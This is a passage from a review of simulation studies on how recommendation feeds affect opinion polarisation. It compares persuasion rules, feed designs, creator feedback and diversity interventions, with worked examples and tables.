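The result at φ = 0 is harder to reconcile with lasting camps. If the communities had stayed where they started, extreme items would have spread furthest, but Oliveira and colleagues found the opposite under both posting rules. This suggests that even under conflicting posting, many users' opinions had moved toward the middle of the scale. Opinions may still have formed two peaks, but probably not at the ends.

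The result at π/2 is also puzzling because, under the published rules, nobody receives anything at this setting. No item that enters during a run can be posted by a second user, so extreme and moderate cascades should be equally small. One possible explanation is the items already in users' feeds at the start. Nothing arrives to replace them, so a user at 1 will repost a starting item at 1 hundreds of times but will never post one at 0. Extreme items would then have larger cascades if the comparison counted posts instead of users. According to de Arruda and colleagues, the software records both numbers, but there is no direct evidence that anyone mixed them up.

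The total number of cascades is a better check on what happened. In 100 runs of a million rounds at μ = 0.2, users consider about 20 million new items. Under conflicting posting, they post half of these whatever their opinions, which would give about 10 million cascades at every φ. Under aligned posting, the share depends on their opinions, and is a half for users at 0 and a quarter for users at −1 or 1, who have agreeable items on only one side.

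| Situation | Cascades, in millions |
|---|---|
| Calculated for aligned posting, everyone at −1 or 1 | 5.0 |
| Reported at φ = π/2 | 5.09 |
| Calculated for aligned posting, opinions spread evenly | 8.5 |
| Reported at φ = 3π/8 | 8.90 |
| Reported at φ = 0 | 9.37 |
| Calculated for aligned posting, everyone at 0 | 10.0 |

Oliveira and colleagues don't specify which posting rule produced their totals, but only aligned posting fits all three. The total at π/2 is within 2% of what a completely frozen population would produce. The other two are higher than an even spread of opinions would produce, so users must have spent most of these runs fairly close to the centre. These runs used μ = 0.2, where the bimodality coefficient still varied widely, so some runs with high coefficients may have had camps much closer together than the coefficient suggests.

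### Would more varied content heal a split?

This experiment supports Oliveira and colleagues' advice to increase the diversity of content, but only under some conditions. With aligned posting and a feed that delivers posts, raising μ from 0.1 to 0.3 brought most runs below the threshold. The same increase did not help at φ = π/2, and the researchers report no such benefit under conflicting posting.

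So the advice depends on why people share things. De Arruda and colleagues justify conflicting posting by pointing to quote posts on X, in which users repeat something they dislike and add a critical comment. If much of the sharing on a platform is like this, the experiment gives little reason to expect more new content to help.

It also depends on what the new content is like. In the model, new items always come evenly from the whole scale, and the moderate ones draw aligned communities inward. If all new items instead came from below −0.5 or above 0.5, users at 1 would post only items between 0.5 and 1, and their community would settle somewhere in that range, however high μ was. A platform that showed people more new posts from committed partisans would therefore raise μ without supplying the moderate items that draw communities inward.

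The moderate items that change a reader's opinion in these runs come almost entirely from the reader's own community. In the first rounds, 85% of aligned posts from the other community repel a reader at 1. A closer real-world equivalent would therefore be showing people a wider range of views from sources they already follow, rather than the common proposal to show them more of the other side.

The recommendation control can matter more than the supply of content. *Control over Recommendation Algorithms in Heterogeneous Modular Systems with Dynamic Opinions* makes the general point that ranking systems can also depolarise. In the two-community network, no increase in μ can move users frozen at φ = π/2, but under aligned posting, changing φ to 0 would.

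These runs can't show what divides a population in the first place, because the researchers set up the division at the start. A feed might preserve two camps it would never have created, or end a split it would not have prevented. Identifying causes requires runs that start with mixed opinions. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues ran such a test on a two-community network and found echo chambers in about half of runs, but they used different posting and recommendation rules.

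The second of Oliveira and colleagues' two experiments starts from a more extreme division than the first produced, so they don't show whether more new content would reunite the camps that formed in the first. A direct test would take a network that had already split at μ = 0.1, raise μ to 1 and continue the run. If the camps then merged, more new content could repair a division as well as prevent one. If they stayed apart, a platform would have to act before the split.

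## Other feed rules and other assumptions about persuasion

In the models covered so far, what the feed shows usually depends on how two users' opinions compare, and in Oliveira and colleagues' family of models, items far from a reader's opinion tend to push that opinion further away. Other researchers have simulated feeds that sort posts, adapt to likes or suggest new contacts, and many assume that readers are never pushed away. A feed that favours like-minded people divides the population in some of these models and unites it in others, mostly because the modellers make different assumptions about persuasion.

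### Meeting similar people more often

Sîrbu, Pedreschi and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithmic bias amplifies opinion fragmentation and polarization*, added a simple feed to Deffuant and colleagues' bounded-confidence model, with opinions from 0 to 1. In the original model, any two people are equally likely to meet. In the new version, the program picks one person at random and then chooses a partner with a probability proportional to

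1/d^γ

where d is the distance between their opinions and γ is the strength of the bias. At γ = 0 the model is the original one. At γ = 1, someone 0.1 away is four times as likely to be chosen as someone 0.4 away, and at γ = 1.6 about nine times as likely.

The simulations used 500 people, with 100 runs for each combination of settings. To count groups, Sîrbu and colleagues used a formula that gives small groups less weight, so two equal groups count as 2 and an 80–20 split counts as about 1.5.

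| Confidence limit | Without bias | With bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Two groups | The average rises towards three |
| 0.32 | One group | The average is close to two at γ = 1.6 |
| 0.35 | One group | More groups start to appear at γ = 1.3 |
| Above 0.4 | One group | One group, but it takes much longer to form |

The delay can matter as much as the number of groups. With a limit of 0.4, the number of meetings needed grows roughly as exp(γ^3.4), so γ = 1.6 requires well over 100 times as many as no bias. Most meetings are between people who already agree, so they barely change anyone's opinion. A real population might never reach the consensus that the model eventually produces.

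The bias affects opinions only by changing who meets whom within the confidence limit, because people further apart do not influence each other. A feed that only hid posts from beyond the limit would not change where opinions end up in this model. Favouring people with the closest opinions probably divides the population because tight groups form early and can drift further apart than the limit before their members have met often enough for the groups to merge.

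Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues, whose model includes repulsion, found by contrast that a feed that favoured agreement ended in a loose consensus. Sîrbu and colleagues themselves suggest that if people could also push each other away, bringing similar people together might reduce disagreement and help consensus.

The effect of algorithmic bias can also depend on the simulation's starting point. *Mass media impact on opinion evolution in biased digital environments* extends this model with mass media and with confidence limits that differ between people. When the simulation started from a real Twitter network of Italian users arguing about footballers taking the knee at EURO 2020, algorithmic bias reduced polarisation. But the runs shown in the paper also included a media source, so the starting network may not be the only reason for the reversal.

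### Sorting a short feed

Perra and Rocha (2018), in *Modelling Opinion Dynamics in the Age of Algorithmic Personalisation*, simulated 100,000 users who each hold one of two opinions, A or B. When users become active, they post their opinion to all their friends and then read a feed that shows at most 20 posts and leaves out the rest. If 30% of the posts shown support A, the user adopts A with a probability of 30% and B otherwise, regardless of their current opinion.

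Perra and Rocha compared four ways to fill the feed: at random, oldest posts first, newest posts first, and posts that match the user's current opinion first. When half the users started with each opinion, the shares stayed about equal under all four. When only 20% started with opinion A, that share was stable under the first three, but within 500 steps the fourth cut it to between 6% and 9%, depending on the network.

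Suppose, for example, that 30 posts are waiting for each user, 6 for A and 24 for B. A user who holds B sees 20 posts for B and cannot change their mind. A user who holds A sees all 6 posts for A and 14 for B, so they have a 70% chance of switching. If there were 15 posts for each opinion, every user would see 15 posts they agreed with and 5 they didn't, and equal numbers would switch each way. Preference sorting therefore helps whichever opinion is ahead, which moves the population towards agreement. But it doesn't eliminate the minority, even when only 1% of users hold its opinion at the start.

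The same feeds could produce echo chambers without changing the overall share of each opinion. This happened mainly in clustered networks, where a user's friends tend to be friends with each other. When opinions were initially split 20 to 80, neighbourhoods dominated by the minority opinion became about 100 times as common in these networks as they had been at the start.

When the feed held only five posts, random and newest-first selection produced stronger echo chambers than preference sorting did. Perra and Rocha suggest that preference sorting shows people in a local minority more posts from the few who agree with them, which can stop a neighbourhood from becoming unanimous.

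A platform that pushed one opinion had a much larger effect than any of the sorting rules. When it replaced 10% of the posts in every feed with posts for A, almost everyone held A after 500 steps, even if only 20% had held it at the start. Users surrounded by supporters of B still saw some posts for A, while users surrounded by supporters of A saw only posts for A. The model leaves out stubborn users, who would presumably slow the spread of A.

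### A feed that learns from likes

A real platform can't read its users' opinions, so it has to infer what they want from what they do. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (Davidson and Ye, 2025) simulates such a feed, inspired by TikTok's For You page. At each step, each of the 500 users receives one video, whose position on the issue is one of a fixed number of evenly spaced points from −1 to 1. They watch part of it and can like it, dislike it or do neither. Their opinion then moves towards the video's position, moving further the more they watch, but is also pulled weakly back towards the opinion they started with.

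The feed gives each position a score for each user:

(1 − ω)(A + B)/2 + ωC

A is how often the user has liked videos with that position when shown them, B rises with how much of those videos the user watches, and C is the position's share of all users' recent likes. The virality weight, ω, sets how much general popularity counts compared with the user's own behaviour. Positions with higher scores are more likely to appear, and a separate setting controls how strongly the feed favours them.

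With 11 positions and 50 runs per setting, the effect changed direction at about ω = 0.5. Below that value, opinions became more dispersed and more extreme, especially if most users started near the middle. Above it, both measures fell substantially. Davidson and Ye attribute the fall to a single item, usually close to neutral, going viral and drawing everyone towards it. They measure polarisation by the average distance from the mean opinion, which doesn't detect peaks.

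Nobody in this model is repelled by anything, so the increase in extremity probably comes from the rule for watching, under which people watch more of a video when it is on their side and more extreme. For example, a user whose current and starting opinions are both 0.4 watches 88% of a video at 1 but only 40% of one at −0.2, although both are 0.6 away. The first video moves the user up by 0.48, and the second moves the user down by 0.22. These are very large changes for one video. When Davidson and Ye made users much less persuadable, the feed had a smaller effect but the overall pattern was similar.

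The calming effect of viral content depends on what goes viral. Davidson and Ye support their assumption that viral content is mostly moderate by pointing to harmless memes and jokes. But a joke that takes no position on an issue is different from a video that argues for the middle ground. *The complex link between filter bubbles and opinion polarization* (Keijzer and Mäs, 2022) cites evidence that extreme, moral and emotional content tends to spread more easily. An extreme item that went viral could draw everyone towards one end of the scale.

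Usually only one item can go viral in this model because the feed pools everyone's likes. Davidson and Ye expect that a feed that identified groups of similar users could make different items popular in different groups. *Effect of collaborative-filtering-based recommendation algorithms on opinion polarization* (Bellina, Castellano and colleagues, 2023) studied recommendations based on what similar users choose. Depending on the settings, the simulated users ended in disorder, in consensus, or in separate groups that each focused on a single item.

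Davidson and Ye also varied the number of positions available, with ω at 0.5. When the feed could show only −1 or 1, opinions moved strongly towards the two ends, and users liked more than 90% of what they saw. With three to nine positions, dispersion fell, particularly when the number was odd, because one position was then exactly neutral. With 11 or more, opinions changed little, because the feed could show each user something close to what they already thought. In this model, therefore, more varied content reduces division only up to a point, after which personalisation lets people avoid most of the variety.

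### Recommending new contacts

Platforms also suggest people to follow or befriend, often because they share contacts with the user. Veider, Jäger and Tang (2026) tested this in *How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks*, using a model like Holme and Newman's, in which people either copy a neighbour or move a link to someone who agrees with them. The model has 100 people, split evenly between two opinions. In one version, the new contact can be anyone with the same opinion, while in the other it must also be a friend of a friend.

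When people moved links often and could link to anyone, the network usually split into two unanimous groups of similar size. When they could link only to friends of friends, it broke into many small unanimous groups and left many people with no contacts. In networks that started with a lot of clustering, the most common group size was only about eight. Across the 500 runs for each setting, the friend-of-a-friend rule also tended to leave the two opinions more evenly balanced, which Veider and colleagues count as higher polarisation.

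The rules make this fragmentation hard to reverse. A person without contacts has no friends of friends and is nobody else's friend of a friend, so the local rule can never reconnect them. People must also drop an old contact to accept a new one, because the model keeps the number of links constant. A platform's suggestions usually add contacts, so a real network may be much less likely to fragment this way.

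Suggestions based on shared contacts can still make a network more clustered. Keijzer and Mäs studied the effect of clustering in a bounded-confidence model with 120 people who had an average of ten links each. More clustered networks ended with more opinion groups, and the effect was largest when people responded only to those within 0.1 of their own opinion. A link between two people who already share friends adds little to their group's reach, unlike a link to an outsider, which might bring in someone new.

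*The power of social networks and social media's filter bubble* (Chueca Del Cerro, 2024) also found that polarisation depended on the network. Its model represents 2,500 people with contacts both online and offline, whose national identity ranges from solely Spanish to solely Catalan. Networks of mostly like-minded people produced more polarisation than random ones, and a feed that selected supportive information increased it further.

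Models in which people meet in pairs, such as Sîrbu and colleagues', may miss an effect of posting to many followers at once. Keijzer and Mäs compared the two in a model of 100 people with five cultural traits each, where people were more likely to copy a trait from someone who already resembled them. Broadcasting to all neighbours left more disagreement than speaking to one at a time, and the gap was generally wider when copying depended more on similarity. A broadcast can make several people less similar to a neighbour at once, which leaves that neighbour with nobody similar enough to influence.

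### Why the same feed can unite or divide people

Two common assumptions about persuasion lead to opposite predictions about personalised feeds. Rejection models, as Keijzer and Mäs call them, combine attraction and repulsion, much as Oliveira and colleagues' model does. In reinforcement models, people who lean the same way make each other more extreme. One possible reason is that they exchange arguments. If two people mildly support a tax for different reasons, each may support it more strongly after hearing the other's reason.

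Suppose four users have opinions of −0.7, −0.4, 0.4 and 0.7. In each round, everyone reads one post from each of the others, unless the feed hides it. An open feed shows every post, while a like-minded feed hides posts from users whose opinions differ from the reader's by 1 or more.

Under rejection, suppose each post moves the reader 0.1 towards its author if the author is less than 1 away, and 0.1 away from the author otherwise. With the open feed, the user at −0.7 reads one post from a user less than 1 away and two from users further off, and so moves to −0.8. The user at −0.4 moves towards the users at −0.7 and 0.4 but away from the one at 0.7, and ends up at −0.5. The positive side mirrors this, and after three rounds two users are at −1 and two at 1. With the like-minded feed, the user at −0.7 reads only the one at −0.4 and moves inwards. After four rounds, everyone is within 0.1 of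 the centre.

Under reinforcement, suppose each post contains an argument for its author's side and moves the reader 0.1 in that direction. With the open feed, each user reads two opponents and one ally, so all four move inwards until they reach 0. With the like-minded feed, the users at −0.7 and 0.7 read only their own side and move to the ends of the scale. The two moderates read one argument from each side and stay where they are.

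| How people respond | Open feed | Like-minded feed |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection | −1, −1, 1, 1 | All within 0.1 of the centre |
| Reinforcement | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −1, −0.4, 0.4, 1 |

Keijzer and Mäs illustrate the same reversal with simulations of larger populations. They argue that the evidence doesn't yet show which assumption, or which mixture of the two, best describes online behaviour. Many studies support reinforcement through arguments, but they examined offline discussions, and short posts may leave little room for argument. According to *Polarization on Social Media*, Mäs and Bischofberger had already shown in 2015 that models with different assumptions about persuasion make very different predictions about polarisation.

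The effect of a feed can also depend on how easily people are repelled. The agent-based model in *Polarization on Social Media* has 50 users. At each step, a random reader sees the opinion of an author chosen from the reader's bubble, which is the group of users closest to them. The reader's opinion moves towards the author's if they disagree only a little, and away from it if the disagreement passes a threshold.

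In small bubbles, changing how much disagreement people tolerated made little difference, and opinions usually settled fairly close together. Two groups formed at the ends of the scale only when even small disagreements repelled people. When bubbles included about 80% of the other users, the population reached consensus if people tolerated a lot of disagreement, but it switched abruptly to two extreme camps as they became less tolerant. In this model, removing a filter bubble could therefore bring a tolerant population to consensus but split an intolerant one into extreme camps.

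The researchers then replaced the assumed response with the one they had estimated from their experiment with Facebook users, who mostly moved towards the arguments they read. With that response, less personalisation lowered polarisation. This is another reason to doubt that Oliveira and colleagues' results, which rely on frequent repulsion, apply to real platforms.

Some division can appear without either rejection or reinforcement. In *Recommender Systems Issue Polarization in Social Networks*, personalised recommendations slightly increased polarisation even among simulated users who revised their beliefs according to the rules of probability. Giving users a taste for novelty made no significant difference.

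### Users played by language models

Some researchers use a language model instead of a written persuasion rule to determine how each user responds. *Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to compare recommended contacts with recommended posts. In its main experiments, 100 users with about five contacts each discuss remote work. At each step, one user writes a post, and the language model sets each recipient's new opinion to one of 11 levels, based on the post, the recipient's current opinion and stubbornness, and whether the author is a contact. Users don't remember earlier posts and can't repost anything.

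The researchers either added 200 contacts before the run or showed each post to four extra people. They chose the new contacts or extra readers by shared contacts alone or by a score that combined closeness in the network with similarity of opinion. All four combinations increased the variance of opinions, which was 0.64 without recommendations. The average increase over ten runs ranged from 0.05, for new contacts chosen by shared contacts alone, to 0.12, for extra readers chosen by the combined score. Average extremity rose from 0.80 to at least 0.90.

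The population was divided even without recommendations, and recommendations strengthened the split. Without them, the variance of opinions was 0.64. It could not have exceeded 0.25 if all opinions were on one side of zero, so some users were far from zero on each side.

Part of the increase in variance came from people reading more. The added contacts raised the number of links by about 80%, and the recommended posts similarly increased how much people read. When Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues stopped each run at the same total number of posts received, the increases shrank to between 0.04 and 0.08. None of the four combinations recommended people at random, so the experiment can't show how much of the remaining difference came from matching similar users.

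Veider and colleagues object to using language models as simulated people because the models have hidden biases from their training and don't reliably reproduce human decisions. This makes it hard to tell why a simulated opinion changed. Tests by Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues give this objection some support. Averaged over many combinations of opinions, each message shifted the recipient's opinion by 0.029 towards the negative end with DeepSeek and by 0.022 towards the positive end with GPT-4.1-mini. After a message from the opposite side, recipients moved further towards their own side in 27% to 40% of cases, depending on the model.

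The students in Takács and colleagues' experiments moved away from other people's opinions much less often, although the two tests used different issues and scales. A simulation whose users react against opponents too often could exaggerate polarisation, particularly when recommendations give those users more to read.

Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues defend using language models by arguing that numerical models leave out the content and tone of messages. When they added a dismissive sentence to a post without changing its position, the share of disagreeing recipients who moved towards the post's author fell from 53% to 27%. This shows that language models respond to tone, but only a comparison with people could show whether they respond realistically. The researchers also repeated their simulations with three language models and four topics, and recommendations increased polarisation in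 most cases. This makes it less likely that one model's bias explains the result, but all three models could be unrealistic in the same way.

Donkers and Ziegler (2025), in *Human-Agent Interaction in Synthetic Social Networks*, propose a compromise that builds formal rules for opinion change into simulated users run by language models. Researchers could then see and vary the persuasion rule while the users wrote in ordinary language. The rule would still need evidence from real people to support it.

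Larooij and Törnberg (2025) also used simulated users of this kind to test possible changes to social media, on a platform without a complex ranking algorithm. Like the runs without recommendations described above, such platforms show how much division arises before an algorithm selects anything.

### The models compared

The table includes Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues' test of a feed biased towards agreement, for comparison with the other models. Each group of researchers defined "polarisation" in its own way, so the sizes of the effects are not comparable.

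| Model | Feed rule | Persuasion rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues | Favours agreement, with aligned posting and rewiring | Near items mostly attract, distant ones mostly repel | Loose consensus |
| Sîrbu and colleagues | Similar people meet more often | Attraction within a confidence limit | More groups, slower consensus |
| Perra and Rocha | Matching posts come first | Users adopt an opinion in proportion to its share of the feed | Minority shrinks, with echo chambers in clustered networks |
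| Davidson and Ye | Learns from each user's likes and viewing | Attraction, stronger the more users watch | More dispersed and extreme opinions |
| Davidson and Ye | Mostly promotes viral items | Attraction, stronger the more users watch | Opinions gather around one item, usually near neutral |
| Veider and colleagues | Links move to like-minded friends of friends | Users copy a neighbour | Many small echo chambers and isolated users |
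| Keijzer and Mäs | Favours similar people | Rejection | Less polarisation |
| Keijzer and Mäs | Favours similar people | Reinforcement | More polarisation |
| *Polarization on Social Media* | Shows only the closest users | Estimated from an experiment, mostly attraction | Less personalisation lowers polarisation |
| Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues | Recommends extra contacts or posts | A language model chooses the new opinion | Variance rises by 0.05 to 0.12 |

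## Feeds that reward people for what they create

In the models so far, new content either has a random position on the opinion scale or matches its author's current opinion. On a real platform, creators can see which of their posts the feed promoted and make more like them. The feed then influences what people produce as well as what they see.

Rewarding people for what they create can reverse the effect of new content. If creators in Oliveira and colleagues' model learned that items at −0.8 and 0.8 spread furthest and made only those, each new item that reached readers at both −0.6 and 0.6 would widen the gap between them by an average of 0.12. Raising the innovation probability would then only supply more such items.

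Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, makes a similar argument about misinformation. He describes ranking as a "selection environment" that rewards some messages, teaches creators which ones spread, and gradually changes the information available to everyone. This could explain why some experiments find little short-term effect on readers' beliefs even if ranking does harm. When researchers change the feeds of a few users, creators still respond to everyone else's feeds, so all the participants choose from much the same supply. Clementson's article is a commentary and doesn't measure the effect. Munger, on the blog *Never Met a Science*, goes further and argues that the influence of audience feedback on producers is "by far the largest effect" of social media.

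### Users and creators who change each other

*User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2024) models both directions of influence. It represents each user's preferences and each creator's style by a vector, a list of numbers with one entry per dimension of taste. All vectors have length 1, so they differ only in direction. The inner product of a user's vector u and a creator's vector v, written ⟨u, v⟩, measures how well the two match. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Users like content when the inner product is positive and dislike it when it is negative.

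At each step:

1. The feed shows each user one creator. In the main example, the probability is proportional to exp(β⟨u, v⟩), so a higher β favours better matches and β = 0 treats all creators equally.
2. Each user's new vector is u + η_u · f(v, u) · v, rescaled to length 1.
3. Each creator's new vector is v + η_c · (the average of g(u, v) · u over the users who saw that creator), rescaled to length 1.

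The rates η_u and η_c set how fast users and creators change. The functions f and g have the same sign as ⟨u, v⟩, so users turn towards creators they like and away from those they dislike. Creators likewise turn towards viewers who like their work and away from those who don't. Lin and colleagues have in mind creators who want high average ratings and therefore try to reach their fans and avoid their critics.

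Turning away from v is the same as turning towards its opposite, −v, so each encounter brings a user closer to one end or the other of the line through the creator's vector. If everyone keeps influencing everyone else this way, they can all end up on a single line.

### Why the system polarises

Lin and colleagues prove that this happens under four conditions:

- Creators respond only to whether a viewer likes or dislikes their work, so g is 1, 0 or −1.
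- The size of f is never more than 1, and never less than some positive number L_f unless ⟨u, v⟩ is exactly 0.
- Users and creators change slowly enough, with η_u below 1/2 and η_c at most η_u · L_f/2.
- At every step, the feed has at least some fixed probability p₀ > 0 of showing any given creator to any given user.

From almost all starting positions, every user and creator then eventually gets arbitrarily close to some direction c or its opposite, −c. Lin and colleagues call this bi-polarisation. It includes consensus as a special case, because everyone may end up near c.

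The proof first shows that bi-polarisation is permanent, because once everyone is close to c or −c, all further encounters keep them there. It then shows that some finite sequence of recommendations leads to this state from almost any position. Lin and colleagues construct the sequence by induction. They first gather the users and all but one of the creators, then bring in the last creator and repair any disturbance this causes.

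Third, the feed will eventually produce such a sequence by chance. With m users, any particular set of recommendations in one step has a probability of at least p₀^m, so any particular sequence of T steps has a probability of at least p₀^(mT). The probability that no such sequence occurs in K successive periods of T steps is at most (1 − p₀^(mT))^K, which approaches zero as K grows.

The theorem doesn't establish how long this takes. With 100 users, 50 creators and β = 1, the guaranteed minimum probability p₀ is about 0.0027. This puts the lower bound on the probability of a single step of the sequence near 10^−257. Simulations with these values and ten dimensions polarised within 1,000 steps, even though they didn't meet some of the theorem's conditions. Polarisation was faster when users or creators changed more quickly.

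### Two creators and four users

A small example in two dimensions shows how variety can drive groups apart. Each vector is described by its angle. Creator A starts at 0° with two users nearby, and creator B starts at 120° with two other users nearby. Both f and g are 1 for a like and −1 for a dislike, with η_u = 0.4 and η_c = 0.2. These choices satisfy the theorem's conditions on f, g and the rates. The table compares a round in which the feed shows users their best match with a round in which it shows them the other creator.

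| | Start | After best matches | After the other creator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creator A | 0° | 0° | −9° |
| User 1 | −10° | −7° | −24° |
| User 2 | 10° | 7° | −8° |
| Creator B | 120° | 120° | 129° |
| User 3 | 110° | 113° | 128° |
| User 4 | 130° | 127° | 144° |

When the feed shows people their best matches, each group of users gathers around its own creator, and the creators don't move. The two groups stay 120° apart however many times the feed repeats this.

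In the other case, users 1 and 2 are more than 90° from creator B, so they dislike what they see and turn away, and creator B turns away from them in response. The same happens on the other side, and the angle between the creators grows from 120° to 138°. If the feed alternates between the two kinds of round, starting by showing users the unfamiliar creator, the angle reaches about 173° after ten rounds and keeps approaching 180°.

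If the creators had started only 60° apart, everyone would have liked both of them, and the same alternating feed would have merged the two groups into one.

### Why varied feeds can reduce variety

Platforms often add a little random content to personalised feeds, or give a bonus to items that differ from what the user saw recently. Random content meets the theorem's fourth condition, that every creator can reach every user. Lin and colleagues argue that a diversity bonus doesn't prevent polarisation either, since it leaves the conditions and the update rules in place. Broader recommendations give creators overlapping audiences, so the creators move in similar directions.

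Showing each user only the k best-matching creators breaks the fourth condition. With 50 creators and k = 5, up to ten separate groups can last indefinitely, because each group's users see only that group's creators.

Lin and colleagues measured the tendency to polarisation by the average absolute inner product between creators. A score of 1 means that any two creators are either identical or exact opposites. At β = 1, the score was 1.00 when the feed could show any of the 50 creators, 0.50 when it chose from the best ten, and 0.27 when it showed only the best one. Fifty creators placed at random would also score about 0.27, so the narrowest feed preserved roughly the initial variety.

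The drawback is that each user sees almost no variety. This solution nearly puts every user in a filter bubble, with many bubbles instead of two camps.

The researchers also tried hiding every creator whose match with the user fell below a threshold. The table gives their results for β = 1.

| Matches the feed hides | Average distance between creators | Tendency to polarisation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
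| Below −0.5 (strong dislikes) | 0.98 | 0.96 | Two opposed camps |
| Below 0 (all dislikes) | 0.13 | 0.97 | Mostly near-consensus |
| Below 0.707 (all but close matches) | 1.38 | 0.30 | Many different directions |

The first two rows have almost the same polarisation score but very different outcomes. Hiding everything that users dislike removes the repulsion that creates opposite camps, and most creators then become alike. A score near 1 in this model means that variety has disappeared, not necessarily that there are two sides.

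Simulations that took their starting vectors from real film ratings in the MovieLens dataset gave similar results. A stronger diversity bonus increased the tendency to polarisation, while a narrower choice of creators reduced it. The model determined all later changes in users and creators. Lin and colleagues also found less polarisation when some features of users, such as age, stayed fixed. They suggest this is one reason real platforms are less polarised than the theorem predicts.

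### From tastes to opinions on one issue

The theorem is about preferences and content in general, and it doesn't carry over directly to a single opinion between −1 and 1. The model's vectors have length 1, so with only one dimension, each must be either −1 or 1. Everyone would start at one of the two extremes, with no moderates, and the update rules would never move them.

With more dimensions, one entry could represent an opinion on immigration. But two camps with opposite vectors may differ mainly in other entries, such as taste in music. Their positions on immigration would be about −0.32 and 0.32 if the camps differed equally in all ten dimensions, and could be much closer if most of the difference were in other entries.

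*Social media feedback and extreme opinion expression* (Konovalova, Le Mens and Schöll, 2023) models creators who post about a single issue. They choose among five positions, from strongly against to strongly in favour, and learn which ones earn the best reactions. Each creator has 50 contacts, who are more likely to like a post the closer it is to their own view. The contacts never change their minds, so the model covers how audiences influence creators but not the reverse.

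When contacts were spread evenly over the five positions, feedback made posters more moderate. The share of posts at the two extremes fell from 40% to 29% after 20 rounds if posters saw only likes, and to 10% if they also saw dislikes. A moderate post is never very far from anyone's position, so it gets likes from both sides and few dislikes.

When contacts belonged to two opposing groups and reacted less often to the other group's posts, posters instead moved towards their own group's side. After 50 rounds, 38% of posts were extreme when contacts could only like posts, and 19% when they could also dislike them. But if posters enjoyed being disliked by the other side, the share rose to 54%.

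In Lin and colleagues' model, creators also turn away from people who dislike them, which moves them further from their critics. In Konovalova and colleagues' model, posters normally avoid whatever drew the dislikes, which moves them closer to the middle. How creators respond to criticism may therefore matter as much as how readers respond to opposing views.

### Evidence that creators respond

Konovalova and colleagues tested parts of their model on people. In one experiment, 98 social media users wrote a statement about space travel and imagined it receiving various numbers of likes and dislikes. On a six-level scale, each extra level of likes raised their stated likelihood of posting something similar by about 6 points out of 100, and each extra level of dislikes lowered it by about 5. In another, 600 people repeatedly chose among five options and earned points based on the simulated reactions.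 They chose the extreme options 27% of the time when the reactions included only likes and 13% when they also included dislikes. This shows that people learn from such feedback, but because the participants were choosing for a bonus rather than expressing opinions, it doesn't show that people would change their political message in response.

On real platforms, the clearest evidence concerns how much people post. Srinivasan (2023) found, in data on two billion Reddit posts and a sample from TikTok, that people more than doubled their rate of posting for a month after a post went viral. *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* reports a field experiment on Twitter in which some users' posts were shown to more people. Most of these users didn't significantly change their behaviour, but some posted much more. Neither result establishes that the most responsive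 users hold stronger views, but if they do, extra reach could shift the supply of content without changing anybody's opinion.

Creators also adapt to what they think the algorithm promotes. According to the research reviewed in *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (2026), many believe that comments and other engagement increase a post's reach. Some ask viewers to comment, and creators who believe this may leave inappropriate comments up for the same reason. This supports Clementson's claim that creators learn from ranking, but none of these studies measured whether rewarding creators for a viewpoint led them to adopt a more extreme one.

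### Building diversity into recommendations

Two 2026 papers report simulations in which more diverse recommendations reduce division, but in both, content can only pull users' opinions towards it. The simpler simulation is in De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca's *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026). Each user has an opinion between 0 and 1, which moves part of the way towards the recommended item at each step. The feed normally shows an item at 1 to users above 0.5 and an item at 0 to everyone else, so two groups that start on either side of the middle drift to opposite ends. With probability ε, the feed instead shows a random item from the whole scale.

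De Pasquale and colleagues simulated 100 users for 30 steps, with 200 runs for each value of ε. More random content lowered both polarisation and engagement. The published rule also allows a rough estimate of the long-run trade-off. A user who stays above 0.5 receives items that average 1 − ε/2, so at ε = 0.2 the two groups would settle around 0.9 and 0.1. Compared with ε = 0, the gap between them would shrink from 1 to 0.8, and average engagement would fall 18%, from 0.5 to 0.41.

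The drawback depends on how De Pasquale and colleagues define engagement, which is proportional to the user's opinion multiplied by the item's position. A user at 0 who sees an item at 0 is therefore not engaged, despite the perfect match. That makes sense if 0 means no interest in a topic, but not if it means firm opposition to a policy. They also acknowledge that people engage with content that enrages them, which their formula leaves out.

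The other paper, *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026), includes creators who adapt. Users move towards a mixture of their friends' opinions, the content they see and their own starting opinion. Creators move towards their audience but are pulled back towards their own starting opinions. The feed takes the average opinion of everyone within d links of the user and picks from the five creators closest to that average. At d = 0, it uses only the user's own opinion.

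In simulations with 600 users, 50 creators and two topics, users formed distinct clusters around creators at d = 0. At d = 6, the clusters were much weaker but users were far less satisfied. The best compromise was d = 3, where clustering dropped sharply and satisfaction stayed high. Satisfaction means how close the content is to the user's opinion, so any departure from the closest match lowers it by definition. Clustering is measured by how clearly groups are separated relative to their internal spread, not by how far apart they are on the opinion scale.

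When Schüepp and colleagues contrast their result with Lin and colleagues', they emphasise the social network. Another important difference is that unfamiliar content never repels users or creators in Schüepp and colleagues' model. Their feed also moves people towards the views of friends and friends of friends, which is a smaller step than showing them a random creator.

Lower engagement could have effects that these simulations leave out. In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), a large feed experiment, users shared fewer toxic posts mainly because they viewed fewer posts, not because they became less likely to share toxic ones. A more diverse feed might similarly appear to work because people use it less.

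Diversity rules can also determine which creators remain. De Pasquale and colleagues give an example with two groups of 100 users and one of 10, where creators tend to leave if they receive less than 10% of all recommendations. If everyone sees their favourite creator, the one who serves the small group gets under 5% and probably leaves. The value of that group's best option then falls from 0.9 to 0.2.

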